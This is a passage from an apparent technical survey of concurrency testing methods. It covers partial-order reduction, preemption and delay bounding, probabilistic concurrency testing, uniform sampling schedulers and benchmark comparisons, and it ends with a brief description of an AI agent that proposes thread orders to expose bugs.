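Sleep sets prevent the search from completing two equivalent runs, but the search may still start many redundant ones. Godefroid therefore combined them with persistent sets. A set of options at a choice point is persistent if nothing the program can do without taking one of them interacts with any of them. The search can then try only those options at that point.

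To find a small persistent set, a tool needs to know what each thread might do later. Early tools tried to work this out from the program's text, which is often impossible. *Dynamic Partial-Order Reduction for Model Checking Software* (Flanagan and Godefroid, 2005) gives the example of threads that insert messages into a shared table at positions calculated from the messages. An analysis of the text cannot predict the positions, so it has to assume that any two insertions may collide.

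Flanagan and Godefroid's algorithm runs the program first and records which memory locations the threads actually use. For each step, it finds the latest earlier step by another thread that is dependent on it and could have run after it. It then adds the option of running the later step's thread at the choice point just before that earlier step. The search continues until it has explored every option it has added.

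In one of their examples, the first thread sets x to 1 and then to 2, while the second sets y to 1 and then x to 3. There are six schedules. Suppose that the first run executes the whole of the first thread and then the second:

x = 1, x = 2, y = 1, x = 3.

The last step conflicts with x = 2, so the algorithm adds a run in which the second thread goes ahead of that step:

x = 1, y = 1, x = 3, x = 2.

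Now x = 3 conflicts with x = 1, which adds a third run:

y = 1, x = 3, x = 1, x = 2.

No remaining conflict requires a new order, so the search ends after three runs, one for each class. It never adds a run just to move y = 1, because no other step uses y.

The dynamic method can greatly reduce the number of runs. In the shared-table program, each thread inserts four messages. Eleven threads can order their 44 insertions in more than 10<sup>39</sup> ways, but none of the insertions collide. The dynamic method detects this during the first run and stops. The method based on the program's text did not reduce the number of runs for this program. In a second example, from a file system, the dynamic method needed only one run for up to 13 threads.

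The 2005 algorithm can still start runs that repeat an earlier class, and it abandons them partway. *Optimal Dynamic Partial Order Reduction* (Abdulla, Aronis and colleagues, 2014) introduced the first algorithm to avoid this completely. When the new algorithm finds two steps whose order it should reverse, it stores the whole sequence of steps needed to reach the reversed order, while the older one stored only the first step. It therefore explores exactly one run per class. On the shared-table program with 15 threads, this cut the number of runs from 341,832 to 4,096 and the time from 56 minutes to under one minute.

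The memory needed for the stored sequences can grow exponentially with the size of the program. *Parsimonious Optimal Dynamic Partial Order Reduction* (Abdulla, Atig and colleagues, 2024) presents an algorithm that avoids this by exploring each new sequence as soon as it is found. The algorithm still makes exactly one run per class, but its memory use grows only polynomially.

### Grouping runs by what they read

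Even an optimal algorithm needs at least one run per class, so further savings require larger classes. The happens-before rule puts schedules 3 and 4 of the counter in different classes because the two writes come in a different order. That order doesn't affect either thread, since both had already read 0.

*Data-Centric Dynamic Partial Order Reduction* (Chalupa, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2018) treats two runs as equivalent if they contain the same reads and each read observes the same write in both. A deterministic thread behaves identically if its reads return the same values, so one run per class is enough to find every state an individual thread can reach. Under this rule the counter has three classes, because all four bad schedules fall into one class. But if the test ends by reading the counter, that read observes B's write in schedule 3 and A's write in schedule 4, and the number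 of classes returns to four.

A rule that compares values would merge them again, because both writes store 1. Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and Toman (2018) developed a method that takes values into account in *Value-centric Dynamic Partial Order Reduction*. In their example, one thread writes 1 to x. The other writes 2 to x, then writes 1, and then reads x. The read returns 1 in all four happens-before classes, so their algorithm needs only one run.

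Agarwal, Chatterjee and colleagues go further in *Stateless Model Checking under a Reads-Value-From Equivalence* (2021). They require the reads to return the same values and have the same causal order, meaning the order in which one read can influence another through later writes. They compare four rules on a program in which three threads each write 1 to x and 1 to y, after which one thread reads x and another reads y.

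| What the rule compares | Number of classes |
|---|---|
| Happens-before relation | 98 |
| Which write each read observes | 9 |
| Values, with happens-before for all threads but one | 7 |
| Values and the causal order of the reads | 1 |

Larger classes usually take longer to explore. Chatterjee and colleagues describe the total time as the number of classes multiplied by the time spent on each. With the happens-before rule, the tool swaps steps in an earlier run, so the new schedule is known to be possible. With the newer rules, the tool may pick a value for a read to return and then have to check whether any schedule produces it. That problem is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case. The method of Agarwal and colleagues takes time proportional to at most k<sup>d+1</sup> · n<sup>k+1</sup> for n steps, k threads and d variables. With three threads, this bound grows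 as the fourth power of the number of steps, so the method suits tests with few threads.

These rules also guarantee less about the program as a whole. They preserve each thread's possible behaviors, which is enough to check an assertion inside one thread. To check a condition that involves several threads at once, a tester has to add another thread that monitors it.

### Conflicts that remain

Reduction removes only the orders that make no difference, so the number of runs can still grow exponentially. Abdulla, Aronis and colleagues illustrate this with a program in which one thread writes a variable and N others read it. Each reader can come before or after the write, whatever the other readers do, so there are 2<sup>N</sup> classes. With 13 readers, the 2005 algorithm combined with sleep sets explored 797,162 runs, many of them only in part, while the optimal algorithm explored 8,192,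 about a hundredth as many. Each additional reader still doubles the optimal algorithm's count, so forty readers would require more than a trillion runs. Grouping runs by the values read would not help, because a different set of readers sees the old value in each class.

The shared-table program behaves similarly once its threads begin to collide. The optimal algorithm needs one run with 11 threads, eight with 12 and 4,096 with 15. For real software, the benefit depends on how much the threads interact. On one of the four real programs that Abdulla, Aronis and colleagues tested, the optimal algorithm cut the number of runs from 12,436 to 3,600. On another, it cut them only from 793,375 to 528,984, and the search still took an hour and three quarters.

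Supporters of enumeration reply that testers can keep their tests small. Musuvathi and colleagues argue that errors in complex systems come from complicated interleavings of simple scenarios. Stress testers add threads to vary the schedules, but a tool that controls the schedule does not need the extra threads. The researchers therefore reduced the number of threads in existing stress tests before running CHESS, and they still reproduced the known failures. Luo and colleagues' study of flaky tests also supports using few threads, since none of its concurrency failures needed more than two to reproduce. A test with few threads can still have many steps, though, and the number of steps is the exponent in n<sup>k</sup>.

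Another reply is to control only part of the system. In *Software Model Checking in Practice*, Chandra, Godefroid and Palm used VeriSoft to test the call-processing software that Lucent Technologies had installed in thousands of mobile phone base stations. Godefroid explains that software of this size has too many concurrent parts for a complete search. The testers treated it as a closed box and controlled only the order of events arriving from outside, such as calls and hardware failures. They found significant, previously unknown bugs. But the threads inside could still run in any order, so the method lost both guarantees: a finished search no longer proved the absence of failures, and a recorded failure might not recur.

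CHESS makes a similar compromise by not interrupting threads inside trusted libraries. Its developers added this restriction because limiting the number of interruptions had not reduced the search enough on large systems.

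## The case for few deviations first: preemption and delay bounds

When a search is too large to finish, the bugs it finds depend on the order in which the tool tries the schedules. A depth-first search always returns to the latest untried choice, so it may spend all its time varying the last few steps of a run. An alternative search begins with schedules in which the threads run undisturbed, then adds unusual switches one at a time. Its supporters think most concurrency bugs need only a few such switches in the right places.

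### Preemption bounding

A context switch happens when one thread stops and another continues. Often the first thread has to stop, because it has finished or must wait for a lock. If it could have continued, the switch is a preemption. Musuvathi and Qadeer (2007), in *Iterative Context Bounding for Systematic Testing of Multithreaded Programs*, proposed limiting the number of preemptions but not the number of other switches. Their tool runs every schedule without preemptions, then every schedule with one, then two, and so on until it runs out of schedules or time.

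Some earlier tools limited the number of steps in a run instead. That works for programs that exchange messages, which often do something interesting within a few steps, but threads that share memory may need thousands of times as many. Limiting preemptions doesn't limit the length of a run. Even with no preemptions allowed, the tool can reach the end of the program by letting each thread run until it finishes or has to wait.

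The lost update on the shared counter needs one preemption, between A's read and its write. B can then run to the end, and the switch back to A is not a preemption because B has finished.

### Delay bounding

Preemption bounding works poorly with many threads. Whenever a thread finishes or waits, any of the others may run next without counting toward the limit, so the number of schedules can explode even at a bound of zero. *Concurrency Testing Using Schedule Bounding* (Thomson, Donaldson and Betts, 2014) compared several search methods on 52 programs with known bugs. One program, a version of the dining philosophers, had 13 schedules without preemptions when there were three philosophers and 4,051 when there were six.

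Emmi, Qadeer and Rakamarić avoid this in *Delay-Bounded Scheduling* (2011) by starting from a fixed default scheduler. A common choice is round-robin, which runs threads in the order they were created and switches only when the current thread finishes or has to wait. On its own, this scheduler produces exactly one schedule. A delay makes it skip the thread it would have run and run the next one instead. A delay bound of K allows at most K skips in a run.

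Preemption bounding counts only interruptions, regardless of which thread takes over, while delay bounding counts every departure from the default, including a non-default choice after a thread has finished. Reaching a thread further down the line takes several delays. These are the counts for the counter, with A first in line.

| Schedule | Order of steps | Preemptions | Delays | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
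| 1 | A reads, A writes, B reads, B writes | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | B reads, B writes, A reads, A writes | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | A reads, B reads, A writes, B writes | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | A reads, B reads, B writes, A writes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | B reads, A reads, A writes, B writes | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | B reads, A reads, B writes, A writes | 2 | 3 | 1 |

A preemption bound of one leaves four schedules and a delay bound of one leaves three. Both sets include schedule 4, which loses an update.

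With a round-robin default scheduler, a schedule with at most c delays also has at most c preemptions, so a delay bound never allows more schedules than the same preemption bound, and it can allow far fewer. In a four-thread example from Thomson and colleagues, 11 schedules have at most one preemption and 4 have at most one delay.

With delay bounding, a bug that needs only one preemption can require many delays. Suppose one thread sets x to 1 and then y to 1, and the last thread in the scheduling order checks that x equals y. The check fails if it runs between the two writes, which takes one preemption. If other threads come between the writing thread and the checking thread in that order, the scheduler has to skip each of them. Thomson and colleagues tested programs of this kind, in which the extra threads make the same two writes. With six threads in total, the bug needed four delays.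 Delay bounding still found it after 1,513 schedules, compared with 3,378 for preemption bounding, because the extra threads enlarged the preemption-bounded search even more. With eleven threads, neither method found it within 10,000 schedules.

Emmi and colleagues proved that delay bounding eventually finds any bug as the bound rises, if the default scheduler never loses a thread and delays can reach every waiting thread. The number of delays needed to expose a bug depends on the default scheduler, so they suggest running searches with different default schedulers in parallel.

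### How many schedules are left

Musuvathi and Qadeer give an upper limit for preemption bounding. Take n threads of at most k steps each, where at most b of a thread's steps can make it wait. A run has at most nk steps, so there are at most C(nk, c) ways to place c preemptions, where C(nk, c) is the number of ways to choose c points out of nk. The preemptions and waits cut the run into at most nb + c pieces, and the tool can arrange these in at most (nb + c)! ways. The number of schedules with c preemptions is therefore at most

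C(nk, c) · (nb + c)!

For a fixed number of threads, waits and preemptions, this grows roughly as (nk)<sup>c</sup>. The number of steps is in the base, rather than in the exponent as in a full search, and the exponent is a small number that the tester picks. The corresponding limit for delay bounding is I<sup>K</sup>, where I is the number of times the scheduler has to choose. It has no factorial and no separate term for the number of threads.

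Even so, the count can be large. *Variable and Thread Bounding for Systematic Testing of Multithreaded Programs* (Bindal, Bansal and Lal, 2012) gives the example of four threads with 10,000 steps each. The total number of schedules has more than 24,000 digits. With two preemptions, (nk)<sup>c</sup> is 40,000<sup>2</sup>, or 1.6 billion. At the 330 schedules a second that CHESS ran while searching for the Microsoft deadlock, testing that many would take eight weeks.

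Reducing k is another reason CHESS switches threads only at synchronization operations. If locks protect all shared data, no other thread can interfere with that data between two such operations, so interrupting a thread there has no effect that interrupting it at a synchronization operation would not have. Musuvathi and Qadeer proved that, if a program has no data races (unsynchronized accesses to the same variable), this restriction misses no deadlocks or failed assertions and never requires extra preemptions to find them. In 2007 their tool, an early version of CHESS, checked every run for races.

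According to Bindal and colleagues, this reduces k by a factor of at least 100 to 1,000. If k falls from 10,000 to 100 in their example, the number of schedules drops from 1.6 billion to 160,000, which CHESS could run in about eight minutes.

The condition about races is restrictive because programmers often leave out locks on purpose to make a program faster. Thomson and colleagues found data races in 33 of their 52 programs, and developers would not regard many of these races as bugs. A tool that stopped at the first race would be of little use on these programs, so they instead added choice points at the races they found in ten preliminary runs, much as CHESS did by 2008.

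Bindal and colleagues suggest selecting one or two variables at a time and allowing switches at every access to them, with or without locks. For a program with 100 variables accessed equally often and a bound of two preemptions, testing the variables one at a time requires about a hundredth as many schedules as testing them all together. The tool can find bugs that require switches at two different variables only when it moves on to pairs.

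### Do most bugs need only a few switches?

Musuvathi and Qadeer tested their method on five programs and found 16 bugs. Seven were known bugs that the researchers had put into three of the programs as a test. The other nine were new bugs in a library used in Windows and in Dryad, a Microsoft system for running computations on many machines.

| Preemptions needed | Known bugs | New bugs |
|---|---|---|
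| 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |

One of the Dryad bugs involves a message channel with several worker threads. The main thread closes the channel and then deletes it, but closing it does not wait for the workers to finish. If a preemption stops a worker just before it takes a particular lock, the main thread can delete the channel, and the worker then resumes and uses freed memory. The failing schedule has six other context switches, but this is the only preemption. A depth-first search did not find the bug in a couple of hours.

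For programs small enough to search completely, the researchers also measured how many states the bounded search reached. With at most four preemptions per run, it reached every state of a Bluetooth driver. A queue that lets idle threads take work from busy ones needed a limit of eleven, though some of its runs had at least 35 preemptions. The search found all three of the queue's bugs with at most two preemptions, before it had visited every state.

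These results favour small bounds partly because a search that starts with few preemptions and runs out of time can only find bugs that need few. Emmi and colleagues found a likely exception in a library for coordinating groups of objects. With a bound of two preemptions, CHESS ran 340,000 schedules over several hours without finishing or finding a bug. With a bound of three delays, it found a new bug after 132,507 schedules. The researchers then repeated the two-preemption search, allowing preemptions only in the methods that the failing schedule had interrupted, and it finished without finding the bug. They concluded that the bug needs at least three preemptions, although two preemptions elsewhere in the program might also trigger it.

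Bugs found in other ways provide a fairer test. In *Learning from Mistakes* (2008), Lu, Park and colleagues studied 105 concurrency bugs from the bug databases of MySQL, Apache, Mozilla and OpenOffice. For each bug, they identified the smallest set of memory accesses, or lock operations for deadlocks, whose order guarantees that the bug appears.

In 101 of the 105 bugs, this set involved no more than two threads, even though the server programs can run hundreds. In 97 it contained at most four operations. A typical MySQL bug involves three operations: one thread checks that a pointer is set, another clears it, and the first then uses it and crashes. Lu and colleagues add that heavy load makes such bugs more frequent because it causes more switches between threads, but the failing order still involves only two threads.

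Lu and colleagues counted operations, not preemptions, but the two are related. Four operations divided between two threads can alternate at most three times, so three preemptions are usually enough to put them in any order. They say their results support starting with schedules that have few context switches.

Like the Apache sample of flaky tests, Lu and colleagues' sample contains only bugs that somebody reported and fixed. They argue that unreported bugs are probably less important, but this argument is less convincing for bugs that went unreported because nobody could reproduce them.

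*A Comprehensive Study of Concurrency Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (Gong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in 200 bugs that kernel developers fixed between 2019 and 2023. Of these, 98.5 per cent required at most two threads. But 27.5 per cent of the 200 required a hardware interrupt, and the researchers did not count interrupt handlers as separate threads. A tool that switches threads but never triggers interrupts would miss these bugs at any bound.

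Thomson and colleagues allowed each method 10,000 schedules per program. Delay bounding found the bugs in 45 of the 52 programs, preemption bounding in 38 and unbounded depth-first search in 33. A scheduler that picked threads at random also found the bugs in 45. Every bug the bounded searches found needed at most three preemptions. However, 14 of the bugs appeared on the default schedule, so they are little evidence that a few well-placed switches are enough. One bug that every method missed is in a lock-free stack. The programmer who published it says the bug needs at least three threads and five preemptions.

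### Failing schedules that people can read

Bounding has two advantages that don't depend on finding more bugs. One is that a search that tries schedules in order of increasing preemptions finds a failing schedule with as few preemptions as possible. In Musuvathi and Qadeer's experiments, a run of the Dryad test could contain up to 167 preemptions. A programmer given a failing schedule with that many would have to work out which ones mattered, but would know where to look if there were only one.

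Musuvathi and colleagues replayed the Microsoft deadlock in a debugger. They could let each thread run straight to the point where the schedule interrupted it, and they used these points to find the cause.

### What a finished bound guarantees

The other advantage is a guarantee that stress testing does not offer. If the tool has run every schedule with at most c preemptions and none failed, any remaining bug needs at least c + 1 preemptions to appear.

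Like the proof from a full search, the guarantee covers only one input and the choices that the tool controls. It also holds only if the search finishes all schedules within the bound. In the object library that Emmi and colleagues tested, CHESS finished the search with one preemption but not with two, so the tester knew only that any bug needed at least two preemptions. The guarantee from a delay bound depends on the default scheduler. Finishing the search with one delay does not rule out a bug that needs one preemption, as schedule 5 of the counter shows.

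Musuvathi and Qadeer say that the guarantee also gives programmers an estimate of how likely the remaining bugs are to occur. Some preemptions are much more likely than others, so counting them can mislead, though the idea is plausible because each additional preemption looks like another coincidence. Ferret, a similarity-search program in the collection used by Thomson and colleagues, has a bug that needs only one delay, but the delay has to come at one particular step early in the run, and the interrupted thread must then stay paused until the others have done their work. The random scheduler never triggered this bug in ten thousand runs, although it did find a bug in Mozilla's code that needs three preemptions.

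A bug that needs more preemptions can be far more frequent than one that needs fewer. Suppose that a run has 10,000 steps and the operating system interrupts it three times, at random. A bug that needs one interruption at a particular step occurs in about 0.03 per cent of runs, while a bug that needs one interruption at any point in each third of the run occurs in 22 per cent. A completed search of schedules with at most two preemptions would find the first bug but miss the second, which is more than 700 times as frequent. Ten ordinary runs would have a 92 per cent chance of exposing the second bug, so stress testing is still useful after a bounded search finds nothing.

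## The case for designed randomness: probabilistic concurrency testing

A bounded search tries schedules in a fixed order, so a tester who stops early learns nothing about the schedules further down the list. If a tool instead draws each schedule at random, every run has the same chance of finding a given bug, and the tester can stop at any time or spread the runs over many machines. Stress testing works this way too, but the operating system determines how likely each schedule is. With a controlled scheduler, the tester can choose the probabilities. Burckhardt, Kothari and colleagues showed in *A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs* (2010) how to choose them so that each run has a known minimum chance of exposing a bug.

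A program with n threads and k steps has roughly n<sup>k</sup> schedules. If only one of them fails, and it could be any of them, no random scheduler can guarantee more than a 1/n<sup>k</sup> chance of finding the bug, which is too small to be useful. Burckhardt and colleagues argue that real bugs are easier to find because they depend on the order of only a few steps, and the rest of the program can run in any order.

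### Bug depth

An ordering constraint requires a step of one thread to happen before a step of another. A bug's depth is the smallest number of ordering constraints sufficient to trigger it, however the tool orders the other steps. Burckhardt and colleagues give three standard examples.

| Bug | What goes wrong | Constraints | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering error | B uses an object that A has not created yet | B's use before A's creation | 1 |
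| Atomicity violation | B checks that a pointer is set, A clears it, and B then uses it | B's check before A's clearing; A's clearing before B's use | 2 |
| Deadlock | A holds lock a and waits for b, while B holds b and waits for a | A takes a before B tries to; B takes b before A tries to | 2 |

A deadlock in which n threads wait for each other in a circle has depth n. The lost update on the shared counter has depth 2, because A must read before B writes and B must read before A writes. Either constraint alone would also allow one thread to finish before the other starts, which gives the right total.

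A bug of depth d often needs d − 1 preemptions, but the two measures can differ. Suppose A signals that an object is ready just before creating it, and B waits for the signal. The bug still has depth 1, but it needs a preemption between the signal and the creation. Extra checks in a program can also add depth. If B uses the object only when a flag is set, and A sets the flag too early, the bug has depth 2 because B must read the flag after A sets it and use the object before A creates it.

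### The algorithm

Burckhardt and colleagues call their method probabilistic concurrency testing, or PCT. The tester supplies the number of threads n, an estimate of the total number of steps k, and the depth d to aim for. Each run then works as follows:

1. Give the threads different starting priorities in random order.
2. Choose d − 1 steps at random between 1 and k. Assign each one a priority lower than all the starting priorities.
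3. Always run the thread with the highest priority among those that can continue. When the run reaches a chosen step, drop the thread that has just executed it to that step's priority.

A thread therefore keeps running until it finishes, has to wait, drops in priority, or wakes a thread with a higher priority. The whole run uses only n + d − 1 random choices.

For the counter, n is 2, k is 4 and d is 2, so there is one priority drop. Suppose A starts with the higher priority. If the drop comes after step 1, A has read the counter but not written to it. B then reads and writes, and A writes last, overwriting B's update. If the drop comes later, A has finished both steps and the total is correct. The same holds with the threads swapped, so PCT loses an update in a quarter of runs.

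### Why the guarantee holds

PCT triggers the atomicity violation in the table if two random choices turn out right. Thread A, which clears the pointer, must start with the lowest priority so that it does not run before B's check. This has probability 1/n. B's priority must also drop immediately after its check, which has probability 1/k. B then has lower priority than A, so A clears the pointer before B can use it. The two choices are independent, so the probability of both is 1/(nk).

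Starting A at a lower priority than B is not always enough. B may have to wait for a lock that another thread holds, and if that thread has a lower priority than A, A runs before B reaches its check. This cannot happen if A has the lowest priority of all.

Each further constraint needs one more drop at one particular step, which multiplies the chance by another 1/k. A single run therefore finds a bug of depth d with probability at least

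1 / (n · k<sup>d−1</sup>).

To prove this for programs with arbitrary locks and branches, Burckhardt and colleagues imagine a scheduler that is given the constraints. It lowers a thread's priority exactly when that thread is about to take a step that has to wait. They show that this scheduler always reaches the bug, and that PCT produces the same schedule whenever its random choices match the scheduler's. The tester therefore doesn't need to know the constraints. The bound is also tight, meaning PCT does no better for some programs.

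With three threads and 100 steps, the guarantee gives these figures.

| Bug depth | Minimum chance per run | Runs for a 95% chance of finding the bug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 8 |
| 2 | 1/300 | 898 |
| 3 | 1/30,000 | 89,871 |

For depth 2, solving (1 − 1/300)<sup>N</sup> = 0.05 gives 898 runs. Any given bug of depth 2 has at least a 95 per cent chance of appearing in that many PCT runs, even if it almost never occurs under the ordinary scheduler. This is a stronger guarantee than the 3/n bound for stress testing, because after 898 clean stress runs a tester can conclude only that failures are rare under the schedules that one machine tends to produce. The PCT runs are also independent, as long as each starts from the same state, because the tool draws new random numbers every time. As with the other methods, the guarantee covers only the input tested.

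The guarantee weakens quickly in long runs. Burckhardt and colleagues reduce k by placing drops only at synchronization operations and data races, but a run of the Firefox browser with 12 threads still contained 38.4 million of these. The minimum chance of finding a bug of depth 2 is then about one in 460 million. For a bug of depth 1, the minimum is one in 12, however long the run is. With d set to 1, the researchers found a new bug in Firefox and another in Internet Explorer.

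### A coin flip at every step

A simpler random scheduler picks a thread at every step by tossing a coin. Burckhardt and colleagues give an example where this works badly. Thread A checks that b is not zero, carries out m other steps and then sets a to zero. Thread B checks that a is not zero, carries out its own steps and then sets b to zero. If A finishes before B starts, B's check fails, and this bug has depth 1.

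The coin must land on A for all m + 2 of A's steps in a row, which has a probability of 1/2<sup>m+2</sup>, or about one in a million when m = 18. PCT finds the bug with probability 1/2 for any m, because it only has to give A the higher priority. Weighting the coin towards A would help, but the probability would still shrink exponentially with m. The weighting would also make the mirror-image bug, in which B finishes before A starts, less likely.

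Coin flipping does better than PCT on the counter, triggering the lost update in half of all runs compared with a quarter for PCT. It switches threads constantly, which suits short programs and bugs that need frequent switching. PCT suits bugs that need one thread to stay paused while others do a lot of work.

### Measured against the guarantee

Burckhardt and colleagues ran several programs with known bugs a million times each under PCT. They compared the results with those from stress testing under heavy load and from a tool that inserts random delays.

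| Program | Stress testing | Random delays | PCT | PCT's guaranteed minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnes, a particle simulation | 0.74% | 1.0% | 49% | 50% |
| Pbzip2, a compression tool | 0 | 0 | 70% | 0.01% |
| Work-stealing queue | 0 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Dryad channel | 0 | 0 | 16% | 0.002% |

The tool finds the bug in Barnes slightly less often than guaranteed because it sometimes lowers the priority of a thread that seems to be waiting in a loop, which the proof does not account for. It finds the bugs in the other three programs far more often than guaranteed. The guarantee assumes that a priority drop must hit one exact step, but in practice a drop at any step within a range may trigger the bug, or the program may repeat the faulty code many times. Adding threads to the work-stealing queue raised the chance of finding its bug, even though it lowered the guaranteed minimum.

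They also recorded which of 168 possible pairs of events in the queue program occurred in each order. Stress testing kept producing similar schedules and never covered more than 20 per cent of the pairs, while PCT eventually covered all of them.

The comparison with CHESS is less convincing because it rests on a single attempt per bug, and a random method can be lucky or unlucky on one attempt. Burckhardt and colleagues report that CHESS needed about 200 runs to find the queue bug and 1,000 to find the Dryad bug, while PCT found them on its 6th and 35th runs, respectively. At the rates in the table, PCT would need about 500 runs on average for the queue bug, which is more than CHESS needed, and about six for the Dryad bug.

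### Spreading the runs more evenly

PCT targets bugs of low depth. Other random methods are designed to make different behaviours more equally likely, which helps when a tester does not know what the bug looks like.

Partial-order sampling (POS, 2018) makes the possible orders of conflicting steps, such as a read and a write of the same variable, more equally likely. Xu, Wolff and colleagues describe how it works in *Concurrency Fuzzing of the Linux Kernel with eBPF* (2025). The scheduler gives each thread a random priority and runs one step of the thread with the highest priority. It then assigns a new random priority to that thread and to any thread whose next step conflicts with the step just taken.

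Suppose A is about to write to x, while B has ten steps on other variables before its own write to x. If a coin flip decides every step, B writes to x first only if it wins eleven tosses in a row, a chance of 1 in 2,048. Under POS, A keeps its priority while it waits, and B draws a new one for each step. B writes to x first if A's priority is the lowest of the twelve draws, a chance of 1 in 12.

When every step conflicts with every other, POS behaves like a coin flip at each step. *Selectively Uniform Concurrency Testing* (Zhao, Wolff and colleagues, 2025) describes an example in which two threads each change the same variable five times. Each of the 252 possible schedules gives a different result. With coin flips, each of the two most likely schedules has a 1 in 32 chance of appearing in a run, while each of 140 others has a 1 in 512 chance. PCT needs d = 10 to reach every schedule, and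 it then guarantees each one a chance of at least one in two billion per run. After more than 25,000 PCT runs, 38 of the 252 schedules had not appeared.

Their remedy is to choose each thread with a probability proportional to the number of steps it has left. The number of remaining schedules that begin with a thread is proportional to that same number, so all schedules are equally likely. On the counter, both threads start with two steps. After A reads, A has one step left and B has two, so A continues with probability 1/3. Schedule 1 therefore has a probability of 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, and so does each of the other five. The program now loses an update in two-thirds of runs.

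Equally likely schedules do not always mean equally likely outcomes, because one outcome may arise from far more schedules than another. The full method, SURW (selectively uniform random walk), therefore evens out the odds only among the possible orders of selected steps, such as all accesses to one shared variable. It chooses in advance which thread will take the next selected step and holds back any other thread that reaches one. Unselected steps run in a random order, so every schedule remains possible. SURW needs a rough estimate of how many selected steps each thread will take. Zhao and colleagues get this from a trial run, which can skew the sampling if the counts vary a lot from run to run.

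### Forty-nine programs

Thomson, Donaldson and Betts give the most thorough comparison of random and systematic methods in *Concurrency Testing Using Controlled Schedulers* (2016), which extends their earlier study of bounded searches to include PCT. They assembled SCTBench, a set of 49 programs with one known bug each, leaving out programs that relied on networks or several processes. They built every method into the same tool and allowed each up to 100,000 schedules per program, or 10,000 for two slow programs.

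| Method | Bugs found, out of 49 |
|---|---|
| PCT with d = 3 | 48 |
| PCT with d = 2 | 46 |
| Delay bounding | 45 |
| Random choice at every step | 43 |
| Preemption bounding | 38 |
| Unbounded depth-first search | 33 |
| PCT with d = 1 | 24 |

PCT with d = 3 found every bug that any other method found. It missed only one bug, which is in the lock-free stack and reportedly needs five preemptions. Another 100,000 runs with d = 6 did not find it either. A different tool exposed it by random scheduling after 75,058 runs.

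The lead over delay bounding is smaller than it looks. The three extra bugs were in programs with many threads, and delay bounding found the same bugs in SCTBench's versions of these programs with fewer threads. A tester with a controlled scheduler would normally use the smaller versions. The results also support the idea behind bounding, since 44 of the 45 bugs that bounded searches found needed at most two preemptions.

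Thomson and colleagues were surprised by how well plain random scheduling worked. They had added it only as a baseline, after a reviewer of their earlier paper suggested it. They think it works because a bug that needs one preemption can often be triggered at many points, and extra preemptions rarely prevent it. Random scheduling did better than PCT on one program with two threads and about ten steps. The bug in that program requires a switch from thread A to thread B and then back to A. PCT's second priority drop may not cause the switch back, because B's new priority can still be higher than A's.

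Many of the bugs were also easy to find. In 18 programs, random scheduling triggered the bug in more than half of its runs, and in eight of those it did so in every run. For five of the eight, depth-first search tried every schedule and every one triggered the bug, so those bugs do not depend on the schedule. Excluding the 18 programs leaves 31. PCT with d = 3 found the bug in 30 of them, delay bounding in 27 and random scheduling in 25.

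Thomson and colleagues conclude that researchers should always compare a new method with a controlled random scheduler, and should treat the trivial programs only as a minimum test. The original papers on preemption and delay bounding did not compare their bug-finding with random scheduling. They used several versions of the work-stealing queue to show the strength of bounding, but random scheduling found the bugs in all of them in fewer schedules than bounding did.

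Zhao and colleagues followed both recommendations when they tested SURW. They included random scheduling and left out 11 programs on which every method found the bug within ten runs on average. The remaining 39 programs came from SCTBench and a set of security bugs. SURW found the bugs in 35 of them, PCT with d = 3 in 33, POS in 30 and random scheduling in 21. Random scheduling did much worse here than in the 2016 study, partly because the programs were harder and probably also because the newer tool can switch threads at every access to shared heap memory, which makes runs longer and random scheduling less effective.

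SURW's advantage was clearest on a program in which 99 threads each write two variables and one thread checks them. SURW exposed the bug about once in 200 runs, while PCT, POS and random scheduling all missed it in 200,000 runs. On RaceBench, which has 1,500 bugs planted in larger programs, SURW found 944 and POS 885. Random scheduling found 489, more than PCT with either d = 3 (379) or d = 10 (461). Zhao and colleagues attribute PCT's poor result mainly to runs with millions of steps and bugs of depth up to 12, which make its guarantee too weak to be useful.

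### Real test suites

Planted bugs may not resemble real ones, so results on working software matter more. Li, Kang and colleagues (2025) present Fray, a controlled scheduler for Java programs that needs no changes to the code. It keeps the program's own locks and adds others to control which thread runs next. They ran it on 2,664 existing tests from three widely used projects, Kafka Streams, Lucene and Guava, giving each testing method ten minutes per test. All the tests normally pass, but Fray found 18 distinct bugs that could make 371 of them fail. Developers had confirmed 16 of the bugs when the paper appeared.

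Adding up the results for the three projects gives a comparison of the methods.

| Method | Tests that failed | Failures not involving timers | Distinct bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| POS | 363 | 159 | 17 |
| SURW | 368 | 137 | 11 |
| Random choice at every step | 291 | 141 | 11 |
| PCT with d = 3 | 323 | 125 | 9 |

Many failures involve timers because Fray can make a time limit expire at moments that would be very unlikely in practice. Without those failures, plain random scheduling makes more tests fail than SURW or PCT and finds as many distinct bugs as SURW. Only POS is clearly better. Random scheduling, the baseline that Thomson and colleagues recommended, is therefore hard to beat on real software too, at least when the scheduler switches threads only at synchronization operations, as Fray does.

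POS was the only method to find a bug that had been in Kafka for about four years. One thread checks that a data stream is not yet closed. Before it acts on this, another thread closes the stream completely, and the first thread then tries to start closing it again. Kafka already had tests that could trigger the failure, but ordinary runs never produced this order. In Lucene, developers had tried for six months to fix a flaky test whose failure they could not reproduce. Fray gave them a schedule that made the test fail every time, and they used it to find the cause.

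Control over the schedule seems to matter more than the choice of random method. Xu and colleagues built a scheduler for testing the Linux kernel. By default, it picks the next thread uniformly at random. One of the bugs they found never appeared in 10,000 runs under the ordinary scheduler, but their scheduler consistently reproduced it in fewer than ten.

### A language model that proposes the orders

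Unlike these random methods, *REINS* uses an understanding of what the program is for, which an AI agent gets by reading the code. The agent first examines which threads used which shared variables in a few recorded runs. It then forms a hypothesis about a bug and writes a plan that lists a few events in order and any values that variables must have at those points. A controlled scheduler tries to enforce the plan and makes all other choices at random. If no failure follows, the agent revises the plan or gives up the hypothesis.

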